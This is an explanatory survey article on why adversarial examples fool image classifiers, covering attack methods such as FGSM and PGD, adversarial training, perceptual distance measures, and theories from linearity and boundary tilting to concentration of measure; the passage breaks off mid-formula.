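# Why adversarial examples exist: the gap between what looks alike to people and how models respond

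## What an adversarial example is and how the gap is measured

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still give the original answer. The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the photograph to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition neural network, which labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then added a faint pattern resembling coloured static. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

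When the network received the pattern alone, the network's top label was "nematode", with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern is not a hidden picture of a gibbon. Looking more carefully at the altered panda would not reveal the pattern either. Each value in the image moved by 0.007 on the network's internal scale, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. Goodfellow explained in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the change disappears altogether in the 8-bit version prepared for publication, so the altered panda exists only in the finer-grained numbers that go into the network.

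So the network can respond differently to images that look alike to people. Researchers have been trying to explain this gap for more than a decade. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to the nearly linear way networks add up many tiny changes, which is one of several explanations that researchers still consider.

### How the phenomenon came to light

The problem is older than modern neural networks. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace its study to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, examined spam filters. These filters were linear classifiers, which gave each word a weight, added up the weights and compared the total with a threshold. Spammers misspelt the words that counted against them and added words common in legitimate mail. A few such changes got a message past the filter while leaving it readable.

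Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) turned the spammer's trick into a general procedure in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that they put online four years later. They treated evasion as a search, within a set distance of the original, for the input that the classifier scores as most harmless. In one demonstration they altered a handwritten 3 until a simple classifier classified it as a 7, though the altered digit bore only a weak resemblance to a 7. In another they attacked detectors that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector.

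The same weakness drew wide attention when researchers found it in the best image-recognition networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a photograph that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, and they succeeded for every network and every image they tried. One figure shows randomly chosen photographs, all of which the network AlexNet labelled "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see.

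They also found that the networks tolerated random noise much better than adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel made one small network wrong on every image. Random noise of size 0.1, almost twice as large, caused it no errors. Even at a noise level of 1, where people could hardly read the digits, classification was still correct 51% of the time. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, and random noise almost never points in a harmful direction.

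### Images as points in a space

"Direction" has a literal meaning here. A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The small photographs in CIFAR-10, a widely used test collection with ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each contains 3,072 numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528. If each number is treated as a coordinate, an image is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a perturbation, written δ, is a short move from one point to another.

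A classifier assigns every point in this space a probability for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The answers divide the space into regions, and the surface where two regions meet is a decision boundary. The original panda image and the altered one are two points very close together, on opposite sides of a boundary.

To find the boundary, an attacker uses a gradient, usually that of the loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. The gradient shows, for each of the 3,072 input values, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. Training also uses gradients, taken with respect to the network's weights, so the code for computing them already exists. A single backward pass through the network gives the whole gradient, which is a large part of why attacks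 take little computation.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the usual formal definition. For an image x whose correct class is c\*, a perturbation δ succeeds if

$$\arg\max_{c}\, p(c \mid x+\delta) \neq c^{*} \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon .$$

The left-hand condition requires the most probable class for the altered image to be wrong. The right-hand condition keeps the size of the change within the perturbation budget ε. The subscript p specifies how that size is measured. With L∞, the size of δ is the largest change to any single pixel value. With L2, it is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

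The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in L∞. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 means eight steps of brightness, about 3% of the range. An attacker can change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, and can independently change each of the other 3,071 values by up to the same amount. Values close to black or white have less room because attackers clip the result to keep the image valid, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. The permitted images fill a small box around the original. Counting only whole steps, each value has up to 17 settings, so the box contains up to 17 to the power of 3,072 images.

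### Searching the box

Nobody can try them all. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. The attacker starts from a random point inside the box and computes the gradient of the loss there. Only the signs matter: plus where raising a value increases the loss, minus where lowering it does. The attacker moves every value by a small fixed step α in the direction of its sign. Any value that has left the box goes back to the nearest permitted value, which is the "projection" in the name. Then the attacker computes a fresh gradient at the new point, because the slope has changed, and repeats the procedure. In symbols,

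$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big),$$

where S is the set of allowed perturbations, Π is the projection back into the box, L is the loss, θ stands for the model's weights and y for the correct label. (The loss goes up; the "descent" is on its negative.) On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues took steps of 2 with a budget of 8. A pixel value that starts at 120 and keeps a positive sign reaches 128 after four steps and stays there.

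The panda example used a single step of the full size ε, a shortcut that Goodfellow and colleagues named the fast gradient sign method. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) stress that this method is designed for speed, not to find the smallest possible change. Taking many small steps with clipping gives better results.

Such a search could get stuck at a poor solution, since the loss is a highly irregular function of the image. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended far apart in the box but with very similar losses. The researchers conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with a far higher loss could still exist.

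### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Salvatore and colleagues examined a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, because researchers can only count the images on which their existing attacks fail, and a better attack may succeed on some of those. A measurement of zero is conclusive, since it means a working perturbation has been found for every image. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues found that neural networks at first appeared much more resistant to attack than other detectors of malicious PDFs, but only because their scores were so flat in places that the gradient could not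 guide the search. Evasion became far more frequent once the attackers added a term that pulled the search towards known harmless files. Another defence, defensive distillation, was reported to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then built three new attacks that succeeded against it every time.

Arithmetic alone can sometimes show that a reported accuracy is wrong. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, so a model would have to give them all the same answer. The 70% came from testing only with the one-step method.

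The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which a model learns from the worst perturbed versions of its own training images. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for each image. The outer minimisation is the training, which chooses weights that keep the average of these highest losses low across the data. In practice, the trainer runs PGD against the current network on each batch of images, then updates the weights using the perturbed images with their original labels.

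What the network learns depends on the quality of the inner search. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a network on one-step perturbations, which cut its error rate on such perturbations of MNIST digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets, a network trained this way adapts only to the narrow set of images that the one-step method produces and has no resistance to PGD. Training against PGD itself did improve robustness. Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same design trained on ordinary images. With the same perturbation budget in each test, its accuracy under attack was 56.1% with the one-step method, 50.0% with seven steps of PGD and 45.8% with twenty. Testing with only the one-step method would therefore have overstated the network's robustness by about ten percentage points.

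Adversarial training is harder than ordinary training partly because it has to separate the boxes around the points, rather than just the points themselves. A fairly straight boundary that separates the points may cut through many of the boxes, so the boundary has to bend more, which takes a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class.

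### Distance as a stand-in for human similarity

The formal definition replaces the requirement that a person would still give the original answer with the requirement that δ be no larger than ε. In security work, the distance had a plain meaning. Biggio and colleagues held that the right measure depends on the application and should reflect the attacker's effort, e.g. the number of words a spammer can change before the message loses its sense. With photographs, the substitution works only if the distance predicts what people notice. Mądry and colleagues used L∞ and left better notions of perceptual similarity to future research.

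*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) observes that closeness in these distances is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. To see why it is not necessary, suppose a 32 by 32 image is black on the left and white on the right, and the edge moves sideways by one pixel. Nobody would notice, yet 32 pixels, with three values each, have gone from one end of the scale to the other. The L∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the L2 distance is the square root of 96, about 9.8. An attacker who uses the full 8/255 budget on every value in the image covers an L2 distance of only 1.7. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about slight rotations. This matters for defences because models hardened against L∞ perturbations still fail on small rotations and shifts, according to *Transfer of Adversarial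 Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019).

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) show in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that closeness in these distances is not sufficient for two images to look alike either. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021) points out that an attack within its budget may still produce an image that belongs to another class or that nobody can recognise. This can happen because the distances ignore where a change falls. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. An L2 budget of 4.5, spread evenly, alters each pixel by 0.16, which adds a light haze but leaves the digit legible. The same budget can instead turn about twenty pixels from full ink to blank, which is enough to erase a short stroke and perhaps make a different digit. Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network at this budget and remarked that some of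 the resulting images could confuse a person too.

Robustness tests are therefore better evidence of failure than of robustness. If a model fails within a budget so small that people see no difference, the failure is real even if the distance is a poor measure of similarity. Passing the test shows only that the model gives the same answer for every image within the budget. Those images leave out most of the ones people would consider the same, and if the budget is large, they may include some that people would consider different, for which keeping the same answer is a mistake.

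One remedy is to learn the distance measure from human judgements. The best-known attempt is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018. It passes both images through a neural network and measures how far apart the network's internal features are. LPIPS came with a large collection of human similarity judgements, described in *R-LPIPS* (2023), that serves as the reference for such measures. Some researchers have since replaced the L∞ or L2 budget with an LPIPS budget, and report defences that work better against kinds of attack not used in training.

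But learned distances are computed by neural networks, so small perturbations can mislead them too. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) starts from a reference image and two variants, one of which is closer to the reference according to both people and the metrics. An imperceptible perturbation often reverses a metric's ranking, while people's ranking stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues had anticipated this problem in 2014, arguing that if a network's features place two images that nobody can tell apart in different classes, the distance between those features cannot faithfully measure how people see. According to *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, Sharif and colleagues found that the perception-based measures they examined also could not handle rotations and shifts. No available distance matches human judgement in all cases, and most research still uses L∞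 and L2, which are at least simple to compute and compare.

### Excess sensitivity and excess invariance

In the panda example, the model's answer changes although people see no relevant change. This is one half of the gap between human and machine similarity, and it may be called excess sensitivity. Perturbation budgets, PGD and robust accuracy are all used to measure this half.

The other half is excess invariance, which means that a model's answer stays the same although people see a different thing, or nothing recognisable at all. Salvatore and colleagues produced such cases by running the gradient search with no limit on how much the image could change. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. People still see only noise in the finished images, but the network gives them the same label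 as real photographs of that class. Earlier researchers called such images fooling images. A test of robust accuracy would miss them because it searches only a small box around each real photograph.

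## Theory: how many tiny changes add up to a large response

A change of 8/255 is too faint to notice in any single pixel, but a classifier adds up the effects of thousands of such changes. Goodfellow and colleagues based their 2014 explanation of adversarial examples on this sum, and much of the later theory extends or disputes their account.

### The linear argument

Consider the simplest kind of classifier. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The total is the score, written w·x, where w is the list of weights and x the list of input values. Adding a perturbation δ gives

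$$w\cdot(x+\delta) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\delta ,$$

so the score shifts by w·δ, whatever the image. Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score and can change each value by at most ε. The best choice is to raise every value that has a positive weight by ε and lower every value that has a negative weight by ε, i.e. to use δ = ε·sign(w). Every product then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

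$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, d ,$$

where d is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight. The budget ε stays the same however many inputs there are, but the shift grows in proportion to their number.

For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072. Suppose every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and ε is 8/255. Changing one input by ε then shifts the score by only about 0.0003, but 3,072 such shifts in the same direction add up to about 0.96.

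If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, the noisy image is exactly as far from the original as the adversarial one, in both L∞ and L2. But about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. As in a random walk, the typical net shift grows with the square root of the number of changes. Here it is 0.01 × 8/255 × √3072, or about 0.017. The adversarial perturbation shifts the score √3072 times as much, or about 55 times.

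An attacker can therefore easily cancel a score of 0.5, while random noise would have to shift the score by almost 29 times its typical amount. Stronger noise is not a practical alternative, because shifting the score by 0.96 would require random changes of about 1.7 each, more than the whole range from black to white.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that linear classifiers tolerate more random noise than adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) confirms that trained image networks also tolerate more random noise than adversarial perturbation.

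This also explains why training on noisy images is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on MNIST digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and another with each pixel's noise drawn uniformly between those limits. The first still misclassified 86.2% of one-step adversarial examples and the second 90.4%, about as many as a network trained without noise.

### From a linear score to a network

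Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a neural network responds to small changes in its input much as a single weighted sum would, because its designers favour straight-line behaviour. The most common unit in modern networks, the ReLU, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so its response consists of two straight lines. Networks built from curved units, such as sigmoids, usually operate in the nearly straight middle of the curve. Straight-line behaviour makes a network easier to train but, on this account, also easier to attack.

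If a network is nearly linear around an image, the gradient of the loss does the job that w did in the simple classifier. The attacker's best perturbation is then approximately

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

which is the fast gradient sign method, the single step behind the panda example. For logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, the formula is exact, and no other perturbation in the box does more damage. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. For a network the formula is only an approximation, so its success is evidence that the approximation is good. A convolutional network for CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15% of test images after a single step with ε = 0.1, and on average it gave the wrong labels a probability of 96.6%.

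Taken literally, however, the claim of linearity is false. A ReLU network divides the input space into many regions. Its output is exactly linear within each region, but the gradient jumps at the borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds that the line from an image to its adversarial version passes through many of these regions, which tend to be packed more densely in that direction than in random directions. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation, but it rules out only the strict version, in which the image and its adversarial example share one linear region. The attack only needs the gradient to change little overall, which can happen despite many jumps if they are small or cancel out.

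### The objection: the signal grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016) raised a more basic objection in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. As the number of inputs grows, the score that the shift εmd has to overcome may grow as fast as the shift itself. Suppose two classes differ by 0.5 in every input value, always in the direction that the weights favour. In the worked example, their scores differ by 0.5 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 15.4, and the attacker's shift of 0.96 is only a sixteenth of that. With a hundred times as many inputs, both figures would be a hundred times larger and the ratio would not change.

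They checked this on the same task of telling 3s from 7s. They enlarged the digits from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplied the number of pixels by about 51, and trained a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, on each version. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the digits misclassified took a change with an L2 distance of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, that is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the extra dimensions had not made the classifier more fragile.

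High dimension isn't enough to produce adversarial examples either, even with a linear classifier. Tanay and Griffin created two classes of 100 by 100 images. The left half of every image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. A support vector machine trained on 5,000 images of each class learned weights near zero for the left half and equal weights for the right. Moving an image towards the boundary turned its right half grey, and moving it further produced an image that really belonged to the other class. So even with 10,000 inputs, an attacker can change the classifier's answer only by changing what a person would answer too.

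On their account, adversarial examples depend on how the boundary lies relative to the data, which two dimensions are enough to show. Suppose two classes of points are plotted on graph paper, one clustered around −1 on the horizontal axis and the other around +1. The vertical axis carries no information about the class, and every point lies within 0.01 of zero on it. A vertical line through the middle separates the classes, and a point at +1 has to move a full unit to cross it. If the line is instead tilted until it is almost flat, falling by only 0.02 for each unit to the right, it passes just below the points at +1 and just above those at −1, so it still classifies every point correctly. But a point at +1 now has to move down by only about 0.02 to cross the line, about one-fiftieth of the earlier distance, and anyone looking at the paper would still place it with the right-hand cluster.

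No test on ordinary data could distinguish the two lines, because the data hardly vary in the direction of the tilt. Tanay and Griffin give a formula for the case where the data follow a bell curve in each direction. If the variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the answer for only 0.2% of the data. If the class averages do not differ in the low-variance direction, the same tilt reduces their distance from the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

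The sheet-of-paper example is misleading about random noise. In two dimensions, noise would also push many points over the tilted line, but in thousands of dimensions it would rarely do so, because a random step has almost no component in any one direction. The two explanations therefore conflict less than they appear to, since the tilt explains why the boundary is close and the number of dimensions explains why random noise rarely crosses it.

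### What tilts a boundary

Tanay and Griffin measured tilt relative to a simple classifier that assigns each image to the class with the nearer average. The deviation angle is the angle between this classifier's weights and those of the classifier under study. It is zero for the simple classifier itself and approaches 90 degrees as the boundary gets very close to the data.

In their experiments the deviation angle depended on regularisation, a penalty that stops a classifier from fitting its training data too closely. They replaced 5% of the half-noise images with pure noise, so that no sensible rule could classify every image correctly. With regularisation, the angle was about 3 degrees. Without it, the classifier fitted even the meaningless images, the angle rose to about 87 degrees, and barely perceptible perturbations were enough to change its answer. On the 3s and 7s, the angle rose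 from about 4 to 83 degrees as they relaxed the penalty, and the error rate on new digits was lowest at an intermediate penalty.

Overfitting cannot fully explain tilted boundaries, though, because a boundary can be badly tilted even in a classifier that performs very well on new data. When they first rescaled each pixel by how much it varied, the error rate on new digits fell to 1.2%, but the deviation angle was about 86 degrees. Rescaling had magnified pixels at the edge of the image that hardly ever change, and the classifier put large weights on them, so an attacker could change the answer without touching the digit.

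For deep networks, the tilt remains a hypothesis. Tanay and Griffin based it on how the perturbations look. The perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet looks like fine-grained noise, as do those for their badly tilted linear classifiers. Those for well-regularised linear classifiers, by contrast, are visible and look roughly like an image of a 3 minus an image of a 7. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. In support, it reports that adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lie closer to the space of realistic images. An untilted boundary would produce this result, but the result does not measure the boundary's angle.

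### Theorems on random networks

The linear argument and the objection to it differ on whether the weights line up with what distinguishes the classes. As the number of inputs increases, the score grows as fast as the attacker's shift if the weights line up, but more slowly, like a random walk, if they don't. If the 3,072 weights of size 0.01 from the earlier example have random signs, and the image's values have a typical size of 0.5, most of the products of weight and value cancel, and the score is typically about 0.28. An attacker can overcome that by changing each value by little more than 2/255.

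This is the situation in a network with random weights, such as one that has not yet been trained. Random networks are also much easier to analyse than trained ones, since probability theory predicts how a typical one behaves. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first theorem of this kind for L2 distance. They assumed a fully connected ReLU network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. It has a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before, and a single output whose sign is the answer. For any fixed input other than zero, and for all but a vanishing share of random weights as d grows, following the gradient for a distance of about

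$$\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt d}$$

changes the answer, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input, i.e. its straight-line distance from the all-zero input. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and constants. For a CIFAR-10 image it comes to 1/55 of the image's length, though the constants could make the true figure several times larger.

The proof compares the size of the network's output with its slope, meaning the length of the gradient. When the input is scaled to length √d, the output is small, at most about the square root of log d, and the slope stays above a fixed constant everywhere nearby. Moving the input downhill by a distance equal to the output divided by the slope must therefore bring the output to zero. The hard part is showing that the slope stays above that constant when some units switch off along the way. Daniely and Schacham did this by proving that a random layer that reduces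 the dimension can still produce outputs in every direction after losing many of its inputs.

In this theorem, the errors come from the network rather than the data, unlike in the bounds that hold for every classifier. Daniely and Schacham are particularly interested in cases where some robust classifier exists, since people evidently solve these tasks without being fooled.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example in a random two-layer network. The result holds for widths up to almost exponential in d, though a ReLU network must also be somewhat wider than d. With the input again scaled to length √d, the output and the slope are both of roughly constant size, while the curvature (how quickly the slope changes) is only about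 1/√d. A step of constant length therefore changes the output by a constant amount, and curvature alters the result by only about 1/√d. The network is nearly linear over any distance much shorter than √d, and the decision boundary is much closer than that. Bubeck and colleagues describe the theorem as a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow's hypothesis. They add that for ReLU networks, one direction that does not depend on the image at all would work just as well as the gradient.

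*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers, under a mild condition on their widths. It proved that, even with the jumps in the gradient at the borders between linear regions, the total change in the gradient within a large ball around the input is small compared with the gradient itself. The weaker version of the linear explanation is therefore a theorem for these random networks. However, the constants grow exponentially with depth, and when the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random network can compute an almost constant function, which has no adversarial examples because its output is nearly the same for every input.

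### Convolutional networks

Image classifiers usually use convolutional layers, which apply one small set of weights at every position in the image rather than connecting every input to every output. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that random convolutional networks are also vulnerable to small perturbations. Daniely had shown in 2025 that these networks have adversarial examples, but that result involved larger perturbations than necessary and gave no method for finding the examples.

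The new theorem assumes a fixed number of convolutional layers followed by a single fully connected output. The number of channels (the values stored at each position) must not rise too much from one layer to the next. The activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, must be smooth. This excludes the ReLU but allows rounded versions of it, and Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that a similar proof would work for the ReLU. For any fixed input with no value larger than 1, a single gradient step of constant length changes the answer with probability at least 95%. If most input values are not close to zero, that length is again of the order of ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input values. Daniely and Mehalel note that this is essentially the shortest distance possible, because even a random linear classifier requires a step of that order.

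Their proof follows the height-and-slope pattern, and its last step takes only a few lines. Suppose the output at the image is at most a, and the gradient there has length at least C. Suppose also that the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Then the slope is at least 2C/3 all the way, and walking downhill for 2a/C lowers the output by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C}\cdot\frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3} > a ,$$

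so the sign flips.

It is hard to prove that the gradient changes so little. A convolutional layer reuses the same random weights, so the entries of its matrix are not independent, as the standard results on random matrices require. Daniely and Mehalel handled this with a Fourier decomposition, which splits the layer's input into separate frequencies. A convolution never mixes frequencies, so one enormous matrix becomes many small ones, and the standard methods can bound how much each one stretches its input.

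According to Daniely and Mehalel, *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) removed all the conditions on width from earlier results for fully connected networks.

### How far the theorems reach trained networks

None of these theorems covers trained networks, which are the ones people attack. Daniely and Schacham ran a small experiment to test whether the predicted distances also hold after training. They scaled every MNIST image to a length of 28 and trained networks of two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones. For most of the 1,000 digits they tried, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. That agrees with the theory, which predicts a distance of about one unit times an unknown constant. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear and fail for the same reason.

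Near-linearity cannot fully explain adversarial examples in networks trained against one-step attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack, still fools these networks, so misclassified images still exist close to the original, but the gradient at the original image no longer leads to them. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge that this remains a challenge for theory.

Some theorems include training, but only for networks with two layers. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) summarises them. Vardi and colleagues proved in 2022 that training can produce a fragile ReLU network even when a robust one exists for the same data. Their proof requires training examples that are nearly at right angles to one another, so it covers only a small number of examples. In 2023, Melamed and colleagues proved a result for data confined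 to a low-dimensional part of the input space. Such data do not vary at all in many directions, and a boundary can tilt in those directions without any loss of accuracy.

### Comparing a network with the best possible classifier

Gao and colleagues (ICLR 2026) think the smallest perturbation that fools a network should be compared with the smallest that fools an optimal classifier. They think comparing random noise with chosen noise is the wrong approach, because almost any classifier, including an optimal one, tolerates more random noise than chosen noise.

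One of their theorems illustrates the difference with data built from d random vectors of d numbers, each with Euclidean length about √d. Each data point is the sum of all d vectors, each with a plus or minus sign, which gives 2^d possible points. The sign of the last vector determines the point's class. An optimal classifier assigns an input the class of the nearest possible point. Points from different classes are always at least some constant times √d apart, so an attacker needs a perturbation of that order to fool the classifier.

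If a linear network outputs exactly +1 or −1 on every point, its output cannot depend on the other d − 1 signs, so its weights must be at right angles to all the other lists. In d dimensions that leaves a single direction. The part of the last list that lies along this direction has a length of about 1, compared with √d for the whole list. An attacker only has to reverse that part, which takes a perturbation of about 2 however large d is. The network is therefore only about 1/√d as robust as the optimal classifier. Gao and colleagues use the term "feature compression" for this dependence on a small part of the feature that separates the classes. They see it as support for an earlier hypothesis, from *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019), that classifiers are fragile because they reduce many inputs to a few outputs, for example 784 pixels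 to ten outputs.

Gao and colleagues offer an approximation for networks in general. It uses the angle θ between the network's gradient and a line from an image to the nearest image of another class. If the gradient keeps roughly the same length, an attacker needs to move the image only |cos θ| times the distance that would fool the optimal classifier. Tanay and Griffin's deviation angle measures nearly the same thing. Gao and colleagues add the size of the gap, √d, and a proof that it arises in a network that classifies every data point correctly.

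The proofs are complete for linear networks that meet exact conditions on their outputs. For non-linear networks, the √d gap depends on assuming that the gradients point in random directions. Gao and colleagues trained 50 linear networks with 12 inputs and kept the 18 that classified all the training data correctly and had weights pointing in roughly the direction the theory requires. The theory predicted that their robustness would average 0.33 of the optimum, and the measured average was 0.36.

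The tests on real images are small. Gao and colleagues started with five handwritten 7s and covered part of each upper stroke until a network classified the digit as a 1. They treated half the distance between the two versions as the change needed to alter a person's classification. Perturbations 25% to 82% of that size fooled the network. From ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they took four pictures of English springer spaniels and found the closest picture of an Afghan hound to each. The attack needed only 6 to 7% of half the distance between the paired pictures, and the theory predicted 3 to 8%.

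The ImageNet figures are hard to interpret because nobody knows the optimal classifier for photographs. Two pictures of dogs differ in pose, lighting and background as well as breed, and a good classifier should not respond to most of that difference. Its gradient would then be poorly aligned with the line between the pictures, making |cos θ| small, even if it identified the breed exactly as a person does. The measurement fits the theory but cannot distinguish a harmful loss of information from a useful one. Gao and colleagues list more general data, architectures and training methods as future work, and their short version from March 2026 has the more cautious title *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*.

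Other researchers use "compression" for a property of the network's weights. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that are easy to shrink because a few neurons, or a few directions, in each layer have most of the effect on its output. An attacker can concentrate on those few directions. In the paper's experiments, such networks were more vulnerable, even after adversarial training.

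## Theory: whether such inputs can be avoided

The theorems on random networks apply to particular network designs, so they might not hold for a better design or training method. Around 2018, several groups tried to prove the stronger claim that, for some kinds of data, any classifier that makes even a few mistakes must have mistakes close to most inputs. Their proofs rely on concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces, and not on a network's weights or layers.

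### Concentration of measure

Imagine a globe of radius 1 with its southern half painted red. The northern points within 0.1 of the red half form a narrow band above the equator, and together the red half and the band cover 55% of the surface. In higher dimensions the band covers far more. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use a classical result: on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, the share of points in a half or within ε of it is at least

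$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(d-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

For ε = 0.1, this is about 95% in 500 dimensions, and all but about one point in seven million in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

This happens because the squares of a point's d coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√d in size, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. A point's height above the equator is just one of those coordinates, so nearly every point is close to the equator, whichever direction counts as north. The result also holds for red regions of other shapes, because a hemisphere has the fewest points close to it of all regions that cover half the sphere.

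A good classifier is wrong on much less than half of the input space, but *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) shows that the argument still works if it is applied twice. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of points, and more than half of all points are far from any error. Almost every point, including some of the errors, would then be close to this majority, which contradicts the assumption that the majority is far from any error. So at least half of all points must be fairly close to an error. Almost every point is in turn close to that half, so the distance from almost every point to an error is at most the sum of the two distances.

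### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this on an artificial task in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also cited as *Adversarial Spheres*). The data were points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier had to tell which sphere a point was on. A point's distance from the centre gives the right answer, so nobody has to judge whether an altered point still belongs to its original class.

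Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, rescaling the point after every step to keep it on its sphere. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The misclassified points lay on the same sphere as the data and were just as valid, which contradicts the idea that adversarial examples always lie outside the range of natural inputs. When the researchers repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

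A simpler network shows how such an accurate classifier can still be wrong. Its score is

$$\alpha_1 z_1^2+\alpha_2 z_2^2+\dots+\alpha_{500}z_{500}^2-1,$$

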